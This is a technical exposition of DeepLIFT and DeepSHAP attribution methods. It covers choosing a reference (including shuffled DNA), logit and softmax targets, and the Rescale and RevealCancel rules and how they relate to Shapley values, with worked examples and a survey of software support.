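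The same property can hide features that matter. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, and explained its predictions against an all-black image. Dark pixels received little credit, even where they looked important. When 1,000 random training images were used as references instead, dark regions scored much higher. The researchers judged these maps more sensible by eye, which is weak evidence that the maps describe the network better. But the fault in the first maps is clear without an experiment, because a black pixel always scores zero against a black reference.

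### The usual choices

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they chose all zeros, because the background of those images is zero. Zero is a natural reference when it means that something is absent. In other cases it may not be neutral, and Koenen and Wright warn that it can lie outside the range of the data.

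The mean of the data is a common alternative for tables of measurements. *Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases* describes a network that predicts disease from genetic variants. Its DeepLIFT reference was the mean of each variant over all samples. The researchers had standardised the data, which shifts every mean to zero, so this reference was also a vector of zeros, with zero representing an average person. However, an average may not resemble any real input. The mean of a variant could be 0.3 copies, although a person can only carry 0, 1 or 2, and the average of many photographs is blurry.

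Choosing a reference is similarly difficult for DNA models. These models usually receive each letter as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others, so an all-zero reference contains no letters. In their main DNA experiments, Shrikumar and colleagues set every position of the reference to the letters' background frequencies, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. This reference has a realistic composition, but each position is a mixture of letters, which never occurred in the training data.

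A matched example avoids the problem. It is a second real input that differs from the first only in the feature of interest, such as the same DNA sequence with one letter changed or, for a language model, the same prompt with a different name. If only one input feature differs, it receives the whole change in the output by completeness, whichever backward rule is used. The input scores then add nothing to what two forward passes would show, so the informative scores are those of the internal units. But the comparison gives no information about the features that the two inputs share.

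Sarpong and Commey add blurred images and paraphrased sentences to the list of possible references. They treat the reference as an assumption that a study should report with its scores, since nobody can interpret the scores without it.

### Two references on the small network

The two-unit network from the previous section shows how much the reference can matter. Its equations were

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad z_2 = 1 - x_1, \qquad y = 2\,\text{ReLU}(z_1) - 3\,\text{ReLU}(z_2)$$

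and the input $(2, 1)$ gives $y = 4$. Against the reference $(0, 0)$, the Rescale rule assigned $17/3$ to $x_1$ and $4/3$ to $x_2$.

Now let the reference be $(2, 0)$, where $y = 2$. $x_1$ has the same value in both runs, so it contributes nothing. The second ReLU is off in both runs, so it also contributes nothing. The pre-activation $z_1$ rises from 1 to 2, and its ReLU is on throughout, so the chord slope is 1. The contribution of $x_2$ is therefore $2 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 = 2$, the whole rise in $y$. Changing the reference has reduced the contribution of $x_1$ from more than four times that of $x_2$ to zero.

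A user who finds both references reasonable can either compute the contributions for each reference and average the results, or average the references, which gives $(1, 0)$, and compute the contributions once. At $(1, 0)$ both pre-activations are 0, so both ReLUs output 0 and $y = 0$. From there to the actual input, $z_1$ rises to 2 with a chord slope of 1, while the second ReLU's output stays at 0. Each input then contributes 2.

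| Reference | $y$ on the reference | $C(x_1 \to y)$ | $C(x_2 \to y)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | −3 | 17/3 | 4/3 | 7 |
| $(2, 0)$ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of the two results | −0.5 (mean) | 17/6 | 5/3 | 4.5 |
| Averaged reference $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The last two rows differ in ranking as well as in total. Averaging the results puts $x_1$ well ahead, but averaging the references produces a tie. The second ReLU causes most of the difference. It outputs 1 on $(0, 0)$ and 0 on $(2, 0)$, an average of 0.5, but it outputs 0 on the averaged reference. The single comparison therefore doesn't show that $x_1$ switches this unit off in one of the two cases. In a linear network, the two procedures would give the same result, because each contribution would be a fixed weight times the input's difference from reference.

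### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP is DeepLIFT with a whole set of references, called the background set. With $D$ for the set and $\phi_i(x, x^b)$ for the contribution of input $i$ against a single reference $x^b$, the score is

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x^b \in D} \phi_i(x, x^b)$$

The original version, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used the average input as its only reference, which corresponds to the last row of the table. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) corrected this in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. The method approximates the Shapley value, a feature's average effect over all orders of switching features from reference to actual value. Their paper proves that the Shapley value for a background set is the average of the Shapley values for its members. The proof swaps the order of the averages over references and over switching orders, and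 it justifies only the averaging step. DeepLIFT still approximates the Shapley value for each reference, and averaging does not remove whatever error this introduces.

Each single-reference result sums to $f(x) - f(x^b)$, so the averaged scores sum to

$$\sum_i \phi_i(x) = f(x) - \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x^b \in D} f(x^b)$$

In the worked example this is $4 - (-0.5) = 4.5$. The scores now explain why the output differs from its mean over the background set, and there may be no single input that produces that mean. Averaged scores can also hide differences between references. A feature that contributes 3 against half of the references and −3 against the other half gets an average of zero, although it mattered in every comparison.

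The choice of background set matters for the same reasons as the choice of a single reference. Chen and colleagues recommend clustering the data by meaningful features that people cannot change, such as age and sex, and comparing each person with members of their own cluster. They tested this on older men by replacing features, in order of their scores, with the older men's mean and measuring how the predictions changed. References from the cluster did substantially better than references from the general population. This was expected, because the test itself measured departures from the average older man, but it confirms that the scores measured what they were meant to.

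A larger set of references reduces noise but takes more computation, because each reference needs its own backward pass. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain recordings, used 40 random training samples. According to the paper, smaller sets can give unstable estimates, and the results may depend on which samples the set contains. For randomly drawn references, the noise in the average is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so halving the noise takes four times as many references. A simple check is to repeat the calculation with separate sets and compare the scores.

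References taken from the training data can also hide features that hardly vary. In *Sequence–activity mapping and model-guided engineering of the phenol-responsive DmpR–Po σ54 promoter*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained networks on thousands of variants of one bacterial promoter, a stretch of DNA that controls a gene. They had concentrated most of the variation in two regions, and DeepSHAP scores were high in the same two regions, so they did not present the pattern as an independent discovery of the promoter's structure. If references are drawn from such a set, a DNA letter that nearly all the variants share almost always equals its reference value, so it must score close to zero, whatever its biological role.

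### Shuffled DNA as a reference

Researchers in regulatory genomics, the study of how DNA sequences control genes, mostly use a reference that depends on the input. They shuffle the letters of the sequence they want to explain while keeping the number of each pair of neighbouring letters the same. For example, GATAAG can become GAATAG, which has the same pairs (GA, AT, TA, AA and AG) but no longer contains GATAA, one of the short sequences to which the protein GATA1 binds. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) notes that the shuffling algorithm dates from 1985 and preserves the pair counts exactly. In mammalian DNA, C is directly followed by G much less often than the frequencies of the two letters would suggest, so shuffling single letters without preserving pairs would create too many CG pairs.

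Shuffled copies of the input are sequences of whole letters, with realistic local statistics and few intact motifs. *UniChrom*, a model of contacts between distant parts of the genome, uses them as references to attribute differences in its predictions to functional patterns rather than basic composition. But if a network's prediction depends mainly on the proportion of G and C, the input and its shuffled copies give similar outputs, leaving little difference to explain. The scores will be small and may highlight some minor motif. Comparing the raw output with the mean output on the shuffles would reveal this problem.

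Most recent studies average over 20 shuffled copies, including *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements*, *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* and *ChromBPNet*, which predicts how accessible each stretch of DNA is to proteins. *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo* uses 100. The *DeepExplainer Genomics Example* in the documentation of SHAP, the software library that includes DeepSHAP, calls such a set a dynamic reference because it changes with every input.

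The figure of 20 has some experimental support. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, compared references on DNA with known motif positions. They took real accessible regions from five cell types, shuffled each region to destroy unknown motifs, and put the known motifs back in their original places. They then trained two network designs on each dataset and checked whether positions inside motifs received larger absolute scores than those outside. DeepLIFT consistently did better with several shuffled references than with a reference of all zeros or background frequencies. More shuffles helped, but the gains tapered off after 20. The choice of reference also made a larger difference than the choice between the Rescale and RevealCancel rules.

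The test may overstate the advantage of shuffled references. Prakash and colleagues built the background of every simulated sequence with the same kind of shuffle they used for the references, so the references matched the non-motif DNA almost perfectly. Real genomes have longer-range structure that a shuffle destroys, so the advantage there could be smaller.

Their results also suggest why DeepLIFT might work better with shuffled references than integrated gradients does. DeepLIFT runs the network only on the input sequence and its reference, but integrated gradients also runs it on blends of the two, in which a position can be part one letter and part another. Prakash and colleagues found that the output could behave erratically on these blends, even moving away from its final value, and that integrated gradients sometimes identified motifs less well than gradient × input.

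Shuffling can fail when the model has a second input tied to the sequence. *Epigenetic conditioning improves sequence-based modeling of gene regulation across cell types* describes a model that takes as inputs DNA and its methylation, a chemical mark at sites where C precedes G. Shuffling the DNA moved those sites, and when the researchers computed integrated gradients for both inputs at once, the methylation scores had spikes that were probably spurious. They got cleaner maps by scoring each input separately. For the sequence scores, they shuffled the DNA and carried the existing methylation levels over to the new sites. For the methylation scores, they kept the DNA unchanged and used a uniform methylation level of 0.95 as the reference, which represents a repressed state for most of the genome's regulatory elements. They judged the maps by appearance, without a measured comparison.

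A review of explainable methods in genetics, *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), concludes that there is no consensus on how to choose a reference. Using twenty shuffled copies of the input sequence as references is a sensible default for a network whose only input is DNA, but the evidence for this comes from a narrow range of tasks.

### A logit or a probability

A two-class classifier usually ends in a sigmoid, which converts a pre-activation called the logit into a probability. Either can be the output to explain. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend the logit and give an example in which explaining the probability is misleading. The logit is $x_1 + x_2$, the output is $\sigma(x_1 + x_2)$, and both reference inputs are 0, so the reference output is 0.5.

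With $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$, the output is almost exactly 1. It has risen by 0.5, and $x_1$ receives all of it. With both inputs at 100, the output is again almost exactly 1 (the paper prints 0, evidently a slip). The rise is still 0.5, but now the two inputs share it, and $x_1$ receives 0.25. Its evidence has doubled and its score has halved. The effect does not require such extreme values:

| Input | Logit | Contribution of $x_1$ to the logit | Probability | Contribution of $x_1$ to the probability |
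|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(50, 0)$ | 50 | 50 | ≈ 1 | 0.5 |
| $(100, 100)$ | 200 | 100 | ≈ 1 | 0.25 |
| $(2, 0)$ | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| $(2, 2)$ | 4 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.24 |

Completeness requires the contributions to sum to the output's change from its reference value. A probability can rise by at most 0.5 from a reference of 0.5, so each piece of evidence gets a smaller share when there is more evidence. Under the Rescale rule, explaining the probability instead of the logit multiplies every contribution by the final sigmoid's chord slope, which is the change in probability divided by the change in logit. This distorts comparisons between inputs but preserves the ranking of features within one input. With several references, however, each has its own chord slope, so the ranking of the averaged contributions can change too.

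It is still legitimate to explain the probability when the question is about the probability itself. Chen and colleagues note that non-technical collaborators often find it easier to understand. They also explain a model's loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. In one experiment with a tree-based model of mortality, they simulated a recording error by converting body weights from kilograms to pounds in part of the test data. The error was hard to spot in the contributions to the prediction, which kept the same general shape as in training. It was visible in the contributions to the loss for people who had died, but not clearly for those who had survived.

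Some networks output a vector or matrix, which the user must first reduce to a single number. The model in *Multiscale footprints* predicts scores that mark where proteins bind DNA, with one score for each position at each of several scales. *Multiscale footprints* sums these scores over a region and explains the sum. As with the logit, the choice of summary determines what the contributions mean, and contributions to a sum over a wide region don't show which feature affected which position.

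### Several classes and the softmax

With more than two classes, the final layer is usually a softmax, which turns the logits $c_1, \dots, c_n$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_j e^{c_j}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A feature can therefore make a large contribution to one class's logit without making that class any more probable. To correct for this, Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the feature's mean contribution over all classes:

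$$C'(x \to c_i) = C(x \to c_i) - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} C(x \to c_j)$$

Suppose a feature contributes 5, 5 and 2 to the logits of three classes. Subtracting the mean of 4 gives normalised contributions of 1, 1 and −2. The feature therefore counts mainly against the third class, even though its raw contribution of 5 looks like strong evidence for the first. A feature that contributes equally to every class has normalised contributions of zero.

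The normalised scores can be computed in one backward pass, without a separate pass for each of the $n$ sets of contributions. They are the contributions to the difference between $c_i$ and the mean logit, which is a weighted sum of the logits. The backward pass can therefore start with a multiplier of $1 - 1/n$ at the chosen class and $-1/n$ at each of the others.

The mean gives every class equal weight, including classes to which the network assigns almost no probability. If a feature contributes 5 to each of two similar dog breeds and nothing to 998 other classes, its normalised contribution to either breed is 4.99, even though it doesn't help distinguish them. The difference between the two logits, $c_a - c_b$, is a better target for explaining why the network favours one breed over the other, and the feature contributes zero to it. Shrikumar and colleagues ranked pixels by such differences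 in their digit-erasing test.

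## Choosing a rule for units with one input

After choosing a reference and a target, the user has to choose a rule for the nonlinear units. Each unit has only one input, its pre-activation, so completeness assigns the whole change in the unit's output to that input. Rules can still differ because the pre-activation is a sum of many terms, and a rule can use different slopes for different terms. The Rescale rule uses one slope for all of them. When some terms raise the pre-activation and others lower it, this can hide an input that mattered. DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, uses separate slopes for the terms that raise the pre-activation and those that lower it.

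### An input that Rescale hides

Shrikumar and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers using one ReLU:

$$\min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \text{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$$

If $i_1 > i_2$, the ReLU outputs $i_1 - i_2$, and subtracting this from $i_1$ leaves $i_2$. Otherwise the ReLU outputs 0, which leaves $i_1$.

Take the input $(3, 1)$ and the reference $(0, 0)$. The output rises from 0 to 1. The ReLU's pre-activation and its output both rise from 0 to 2, so the chord slope is 1. The inputs therefore contribute 3 and −1 to the ReLU's output, which the network subtracts. The first input also contributes 3 directly, and the totals are

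$$C(i_1) = 3 - 3 = 0, \qquad C(i_2) = 0 - (-1) = 1$$

The sum is correct, but $i_1$ gets no credit, even though the output rises above 0 only if both inputs do. At $(1, 3)$, $i_1$ gets all the credit. Gradient × input and integrated gradients also give all the credit to the smaller input.

The whole score of $i_2$ comes from cancelling part of $i_1$'s positive contribution to the ReLU's input. Without $i_1$, the ReLU would output zero for any positive $i_2$, so $i_2$ would have no effect. Rescale computes its slope only with both inputs present, so it does not capture this dependence.

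### The RevealCancel rule

RevealCancel first separates the terms that raise the pre-activation from those that lower it:

$$\Delta z^+ = \sum_{w_i \Delta x_i > 0} w_i\,\Delta x_i, \qquad \Delta z^- = \sum_{w_i \Delta x_i < 0} w_i\,\Delta x_i$$

It then measures the effect of each part twice, once before adding the other part and once after, and takes the average:

$$\Delta h^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^+) - f(z^0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^- + \Delta z^+) - f(z^0 + \Delta z^-)\big]$$

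$$\Delta h^- = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^-) - f(z^0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^+ + \Delta z^-) - f(z^0 + \Delta z^+)\big]$$

The two effects add up to $\Delta h$, because the values with only one part in place each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Each part has its own multiplier:

$$m^+ = \frac{\Delta h^+}{\Delta z^+}, \qquad m^- = \frac{\Delta h^-}{\Delta z^-}$$

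In the minimum at $(3, 1)$, the positive part is $+3$, from $i_1$, and the negative part is $-1$, from $i_2$:

| Order | Effect of +3 on the ReLU's output | Effect of −1 on the ReLU's output |
|---|---|---|
| +3 first | 0 → 3, a change of 3 | 3 → 2, a change of −1 |
| −1 first | 0 → 2, a change of 2 | 0 → 0, no change |
| Average | 2.5 | −0.5 |

After the subtraction, $i_1$ contributes $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$ and $i_2$ contributes $0 - (-0.5) = 0.5$. For any two positive inputs, the rule gives each of them half of the minimum.

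The input $(1, 3)$ needs one more rule. The ReLU outputs 0 in both runs, so Rescale passes nothing through it. RevealCancel gives effects of 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to zero but still have to be passed back to the two inputs. The layer above normally puts a unit in its positive or negative group according to the sign of the unit's change, but this unit's change is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore split the connecting weight equally between the two groups. A multiplier of zero would also satisfy completeness, but it would give the same result as Rescale, $(1, 0)$.

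RevealCancel takes more arithmetic than Rescale, since each unit needs two sums and two more values of $f$, but it still needs only one backward pass. The two rules agree at a unit if all its terms have the same sign, or if $f$ is a straight line from $z^0 + \Delta z^-$ to $z^0 + \Delta z^+$. They can therefore disagree at a ReLU that is on in both runs if $\Delta z^-$ alone would have switched it off.

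### The Shapley value

Averaging over the two orders is a special case of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's share is the amount by which the profit rises when that person joins those already there, averaged over all the orders in which the employees could arrive.

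For a network, the players are the input features. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the features in the set $S$ have their actual values and all others have their reference values. If the features switch to their actual values one at a time in some order $\pi$, and $P_i^\pi$ is the set of features that switch before feature $i$, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi) \Big]$$

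The sum runs over all $n!$ orders of the $n$ features. The minimum of two inputs has only two orders. In each, the first input to switch has no effect and the second produces the whole rise of 1, so each input has a Shapley value of 0.5. RevealCancel gives exactly these values.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies a small set of axioms, one of which is completeness. This makes it better justified than most divisions when features interact, although it still depends on the reference. Many orders share the same sets, but a direct calculation still has to run the network on all $2^n$ combinations of actual and reference values. That is more than a billion runs for 30 features, and even a small image has hundreds of pixels.

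### One group of inputs or two

Lundberg and Lee connected DeepLIFT with Shapley values in 2016, when only the Rescale rule existed. Shrikumar and colleagues later presented RevealCancel as a better approximation of those values. In 2019, Chen and colleagues explained how both rules relate to Shapley values. Each rule sorts a unit's inputs into groups, computes exact Shapley values for the groups as if each were a single player, and divides a group's value among its members in proportion to their terms $w_i\,\Delta x_i$.

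Rescale puts all the inputs in one group, which receives the whole of $\Delta h$, so no averaging over orders is necessary. RevealCancel has two groups, the positive terms and the negative terms, and its formulas are the Shapley values with these groups as the two players.

Chen and colleagues generalised this in 2021 to any number of groups $K$. The amount of computation grows exponentially with $K$, because the rule evaluates the unit for every combination of groups. If each input had its own group, the rule would give exact Shapley values for that unit. In the two-group version, the boundary between the groups need not be at zero.

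Grouping by sign doesn't help when interacting inputs change the pre-activation in the same direction. In the first ReLU of the small network from the earlier sections, the pre-activation, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, rises from −1 to 2 as the inputs go from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$, and the output rises from 0 to 2. Both terms are positive, so RevealCancel puts them in one group and divides the rise in the ratio 2 to 1, as Rescale does, giving $x_1$ about 1.33 and $x_2$ about 0.67. Their Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, because $x_1$ alone would bring the output to 1 while $x_2$ alone would leave it at 0.

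In 2019, Chen and colleagues tested a variant called RevealCancel-Mean on the function $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + 100)$. They used a reference of zero and 100 inputs with values drawn uniformly from −1000 to 1000, and measured the average distance from the exact Shapley values. The variant was much closer than Rescale and modestly closer than the original RevealCancel, so the original also beat Rescale. This function suits RevealCancel because about seven in eight such inputs contain both positive and negative values. It also has only one unit, so errors cannot build up across layers.

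### Exact steps can give an inexact total

A rule that was exact at every unit would still not give the Shapley values of a whole network. The small network with one more ReLU after its output $y = 2h_1 - 3h_2$, where Rescale and integrated gradients already disagreed, is an example. The contributions to its rise from 0 to 4 are:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale or RevealCancel | 3.24 | 0.76 |
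| Exact Shapley values at every unit, joined by the chain rule | 3.375 | 0.625 |
| Shapley values of the whole network | 3 | 1 |

The last row follows from four runs of the network. The output is 0 with neither input switched, 2 with only $x_1$ switched, 0 with only $x_2$ switched, and 4 with both switched. Depending on which is switched first, $x_1$ therefore adds 2 or 4, and $x_2$ adds 0 or 2.

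In the middle row, the final ReLU's pre-activation starts at −3, and the changes in $h_1$ and $h_2$ raise it by 4 and 3. Treating $h_1$ and $h_2$ as players gives them Shapley values of 2.5 and 1.5. The first ReLU passes three quarters of its 2.5 to $x_1$ and one quarter to $x_2$, and the second passes all of its 1.5 to $x_1$.

The mistake is to treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ as separate players. The calculation for the final ReLU includes a state in which $h_1$ has changed completely and $h_2$ has not changed. Switching the inputs cannot produce that state, because $h_1$ reaches its final value only if $x_1$ has switched, and switching $x_1$ also turns off $h_2$. The chain rule uses only the result of each local calculation, so it doesn't account for which hidden units depend on the same inputs. In this network, the exact local rule is further from the true values than Rescale is.

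Chen and colleagues prove that the chained scores equal the Shapley values if every function in the chain is linear. For other networks, they classify DeepLIFT as a biased estimator, meaning that it has an error that more computation does not remove. The bias comes from both the chain rule and the approximations at each unit. Methods that sample random orders have random errors that shrink as the sample grows, but they need many runs of the network. Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP) and Shapley Explanation Networks (ShapNets) are deterministic methods that reduce the bias, but DASP can need a number of model evaluations proportional to the square of the number of features, and ShapNets require a special architecture whose hidden units typically have only two to four inputs.

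How much the bias matters depends on how the attributions are used. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over many references. Chen and colleagues consider it more suitable for debugging a model or finding hypotheses to investigate than for high-stakes decisions. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running a method with formal guarantees to completion or using a model that people can interpret directly.

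### The digit-erasing experiment

In the 2017 paper that introduced RevealCancel, Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rule on two tasks, and it worked best in a different part of each network. For the first task, they trained a network on the MNIST digits. It had two convolutional layers and one dense layer, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly.

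The task was to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6, by erasing pixels. Each method scored every pixel for both classes. The researchers ranked the pixels by the score for the original class minus the score for the target class, and erased those with a positive difference, up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image. They then measured how far the log-odds between the two classes (the difference between their logits) had moved towards the target for 1,000 test images of the original class.

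DeepLIFT with RevealCancel at all layers moved the log-odds further than gradient × input, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at each ReLU. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale at various layers made DeepLIFT's results worse.

The difference could come from a unit whose output stays at zero because two groups of pixels oppose each other. Suppose that a hidden unit helps to recognise a 3 and has negative weights for the strokes on the left that a 3 lacks. On an 8, those strokes keep the unit off. It is also off on the blank reference image, so Rescale passes no score through it. RevealCancel also calculates the effect of the other strokes without the left ones. Those other strokes would switch the unit on, so RevealCancel gives the left strokes a negative contribution to the class 3, which correctly marks them as the pixels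 to erase. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the worse results when Rescale replaced RevealCancel.

### The simulated DNA experiment

The second task used artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. Shrikumar and colleagues drew the letters at random with realistic frequencies and inserted motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, at random positions, with up to three copies of each. The sequences were split equally among those with both motifs, only GATA1, only TAL1 and neither. The network made three yes-or-no predictions for each sequence: whether both motifs were present, whether GATA1 was present and whether TAL1 was present. It had two convolutional layers, a step that averaged each detector's output over the whole sequence, and one dense layer.

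The researchers took the five best matches to each motif in every test sequence and compared the strength of each match with its total attribution score. They measured strength as the log-odds that the letters came from the motif rather than the background. A good method should give TAL1 matches high scores on the TAL1 question and low scores on the GATA1 question. On the question about both motifs, each motif should score higher when the other is present.

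That last question resembles the minimum because the answer is yes only if both inputs are present. Rescale, integrated gradients and gradient × input occasionally gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less on this question, even though the sequence contained both motifs. Using RevealCancel in the dense layer, where the network combines the evidence for the two motifs, corrected these errors. Guided backpropagation multiplied by the input's difference from reference also missed none of the strong matches, but it assigned importance to TAL1 on the question about GATA1 too.

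When Shrikumar and colleagues used RevealCancel throughout the network, the scores were noisier than when they used Rescale in the two convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the dense layer. Mixing the rules preserves completeness, because the chain rule requires only that each local rule be complete.

The RevealCancel scores also fell into distinct tiers. If a sequence contained several TAL1 motifs, RevealCancel divided the credit for the presence of TAL1 among them, so each motif scored lower than it would have alone. A reader who compares motif scores between sequences could mistake these lower scores for weaker binding.

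Shrikumar and colleagues tested their own method, using one small network for each task. But the correct answers were known in the DNA simulation, which supports its results on missed motifs.

### Why Rescale can be less noisy

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the noise comes from units that stay off. Consider a motif detector with a pre-activation of −3 on the reference. At some position in the sequence, a few letters match by chance and raise the pre-activation by 4, while the mismatched letters lower it by 2. The result is −1, so the detector is off in both runs, and Rescale gives every letter a score of zero through it.

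RevealCancel also evaluates the unit with the positive part alone, which would have brought both the pre-activation and the output to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives the matching letters a contribution of 0.5 and the mismatched letters −0.5. These scores describe a partial match that the detector correctly did not respond to. A convolutional layer applies each detector at nearly every position, and most positions contain no motif, so such scores can appear all along the sequence. The scores in each pair sum to zero, so checking the total does not reveal them.

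The ReLU in the minimum at $(1, 3)$ produces the same pair of effects, 0.5 and −0.5, where they are needed to give both inputs their credit. The formula gives the same result whether a cancellation is meaningful or due to chance, so choosing between the rules requires an assumption about the layer. Rescale suits a layer of detectors whose thresholds filter out noise, and RevealCancel suits a layer that combines evidence, where one input can suppress the effect of another. The mixture used for DNA follows this reasoning, but Rescale did worse on the digits, so it would be risky to assume that every convolutional layer filters noise.

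### Which rule the software offers

The choice of library often determines which rule is used. The original *DeepLIFT* code, from the kundajelab group, offers both rules and has a genomics setting that uses RevealCancel on dense layers and Rescale on convolutional ones. However, it supports only a limited range of architectures, and the group tested the current version with old releases of Keras (2.2.4) and TensorFlow (1.14.0).

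The R package innsight is a maintained alternative, with a release in March 2025 (Koenen, 2025, *Package {innsight}*). Its manual page, *DeepLift*, lists both rules, and its source code, *Deep learning important features (DeepLift)*, sets Rescale as the default for both DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, so users have to request RevealCancel.

Most other software has only Rescale. Captum's *DeepLift* documentation page lists RevealCancel as planned for later releases, but Captum's newer code for operations such as exponentials and powers also uses Rescale. According to *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*, the genomics library tangermeme bases its implementation on Captum's and uses Rescale. The DeepSHAP implementation in the SHAP library also lacks RevealCancel, according to kundajelab.

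These libraries override derivatives, which makes RevealCancel hard to add. Rescale needs only one slope for each ReLU, but RevealCancel can need two. For the minimum of $i_1$ and $i_2$ at $(3, 1)$, it needs a slope of $2.5/3$ for $i_1$ and $0.5$ for $i_2$ at the same ReLU, so a programmer would have to change the backward step for the weighted sum as well as the one for the ReLU.

### Recent use and a simple check

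Several papers from 2026 use or describe the rules without testing them against each other. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses Rescale to explain models that detect attacks on computer networks. It replaces the usual zero reference with an observed one but keeps the propagation rule. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) describes both rules and notes that RevealCancel is similar to Shapley values.

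The choice between Rescale and RevealCancel depends on whether terms of opposite sign meet at a unit that is nonlinear within their range. Sarpong and Commey instead assign Rescale to monotone nonlinear functions, which only rise or only fall, and say RevealCancel handles non-monotone ones. But the ReLU is monotone, and Rescale still assigns zero contribution to one input of a minimum computed with it.

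*Expresso-AI* (2026) applies Rescale to a 50-layer video model for diagnosing depression. It presumes that other methods with the conservation property, such as LRP and integrated gradients, would give similar interpretations. Conservation alone does not justify this, because DeepLIFT's two rules divide the same total differently when a network computes a minimum.

If only Rescale is available, four forward passes can show whether it has missed an interaction between two features. The user keeps all other features fixed and runs the network with both features at their reference values, with each one switched to its actual value alone, and with both switched. For the minimum, the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which shows that neither input has any effect without the other. The same four runs work for two groups of features, such as the letters of one motif and those of another.

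## Handling products, pooling, attention and normalisation

The rules so far cover units that sum their inputs and then apply a function of one number. But recurrent networks use gates that multiply two signals, pooling layers keep the largest of several numbers, and transformers, the architecture behind current language models, multiply and divide changing quantities in every layer. None of these operations has a chord slope, because each has several changing inputs. The product $ab$, for example, has two input changes, $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$, but only one output change. Completeness fixes only the total contribution, so another rule has to divide it between the inputs.

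### Counting a product twice

Ancona and colleagues gave a small function for which DeepLIFT loses completeness:

$$h(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_2)$$

Between the reference $(0, 0)$ and the input $(3, 2)$, the outputs $a$ and $b$ of the two ReLUs both rise from 0 to 2, so their product rises from 0 to 4. The Rescale rule handles the ReLUs correctly. The first has a chord slope of $2/3$, which converts the change of 3 in $x_1$ into a change of 2 in $a$, and the second has a chord slope of 1.

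The error comes from the product, where Ancona and colleagues' formulation of DeepLIFT keeps the ordinary derivatives. The derivative of $ab$ with respect to $a$ is $b$, and the derivative with respect to $b$ is $a$. Both equal 2 at the actual input, so the contributions are

$$C(x_1) = 3 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 2 = 4, \qquad C(x_2) = 2 \cdot 1 \cdot 2 = 4$$

They sum to 8, twice the true change. Each factor gets credit for the whole product, because its derivative treats the other factor as if it had its final value from the start. The general formula is

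$$\Delta(ab) = b\,\Delta a + a\,\Delta b - \Delta a\,\Delta b$$

The sum of the two gradient terms therefore differs from the true change by $\Delta a\,\Delta b$, which is zero only if one of the factors is the same in both runs.

Integrated gradients gives $8/3$ and $4/3$ here, which sum to 4. Ancona and colleagues also found the problem in real recurrent networks with multiplicative gates, where DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients and failed to produce meaningful results.

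### The symmetric rule

The repair is to multiply each factor's change by the average of the other factor's two values:

$$C(a) = \frac{b + b^0}{2}\,\Delta a, \qquad C(b) = \frac{a + a^0}{2}\,\Delta b$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives $ab - a^0b^0$, so the sum is always exact. In the example, each average is 1 and each change is 2, so each factor contributes 2. The chord slopes of the ReLUs then pass these amounts on to $x_1$ and $x_2$ unchanged.

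This is the Shapley value with the two factors as players. If $a$ switches first, the product changes by $b^0\,\Delta a$, because $b$ still has its reference value. If $a$ switches second, the product changes by $b\,\Delta a$. The average over the two orders is the formula above. The same calculation works for any operation $g(a, b)$ with two inputs:

$$C(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[g(a, b^0) - g(a^0, b^0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[g(a, b) - g(a^0, b)\big]$$

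Captum applies this formula to products, divisions, minima and maxima of two quantities, following the SHAP library.

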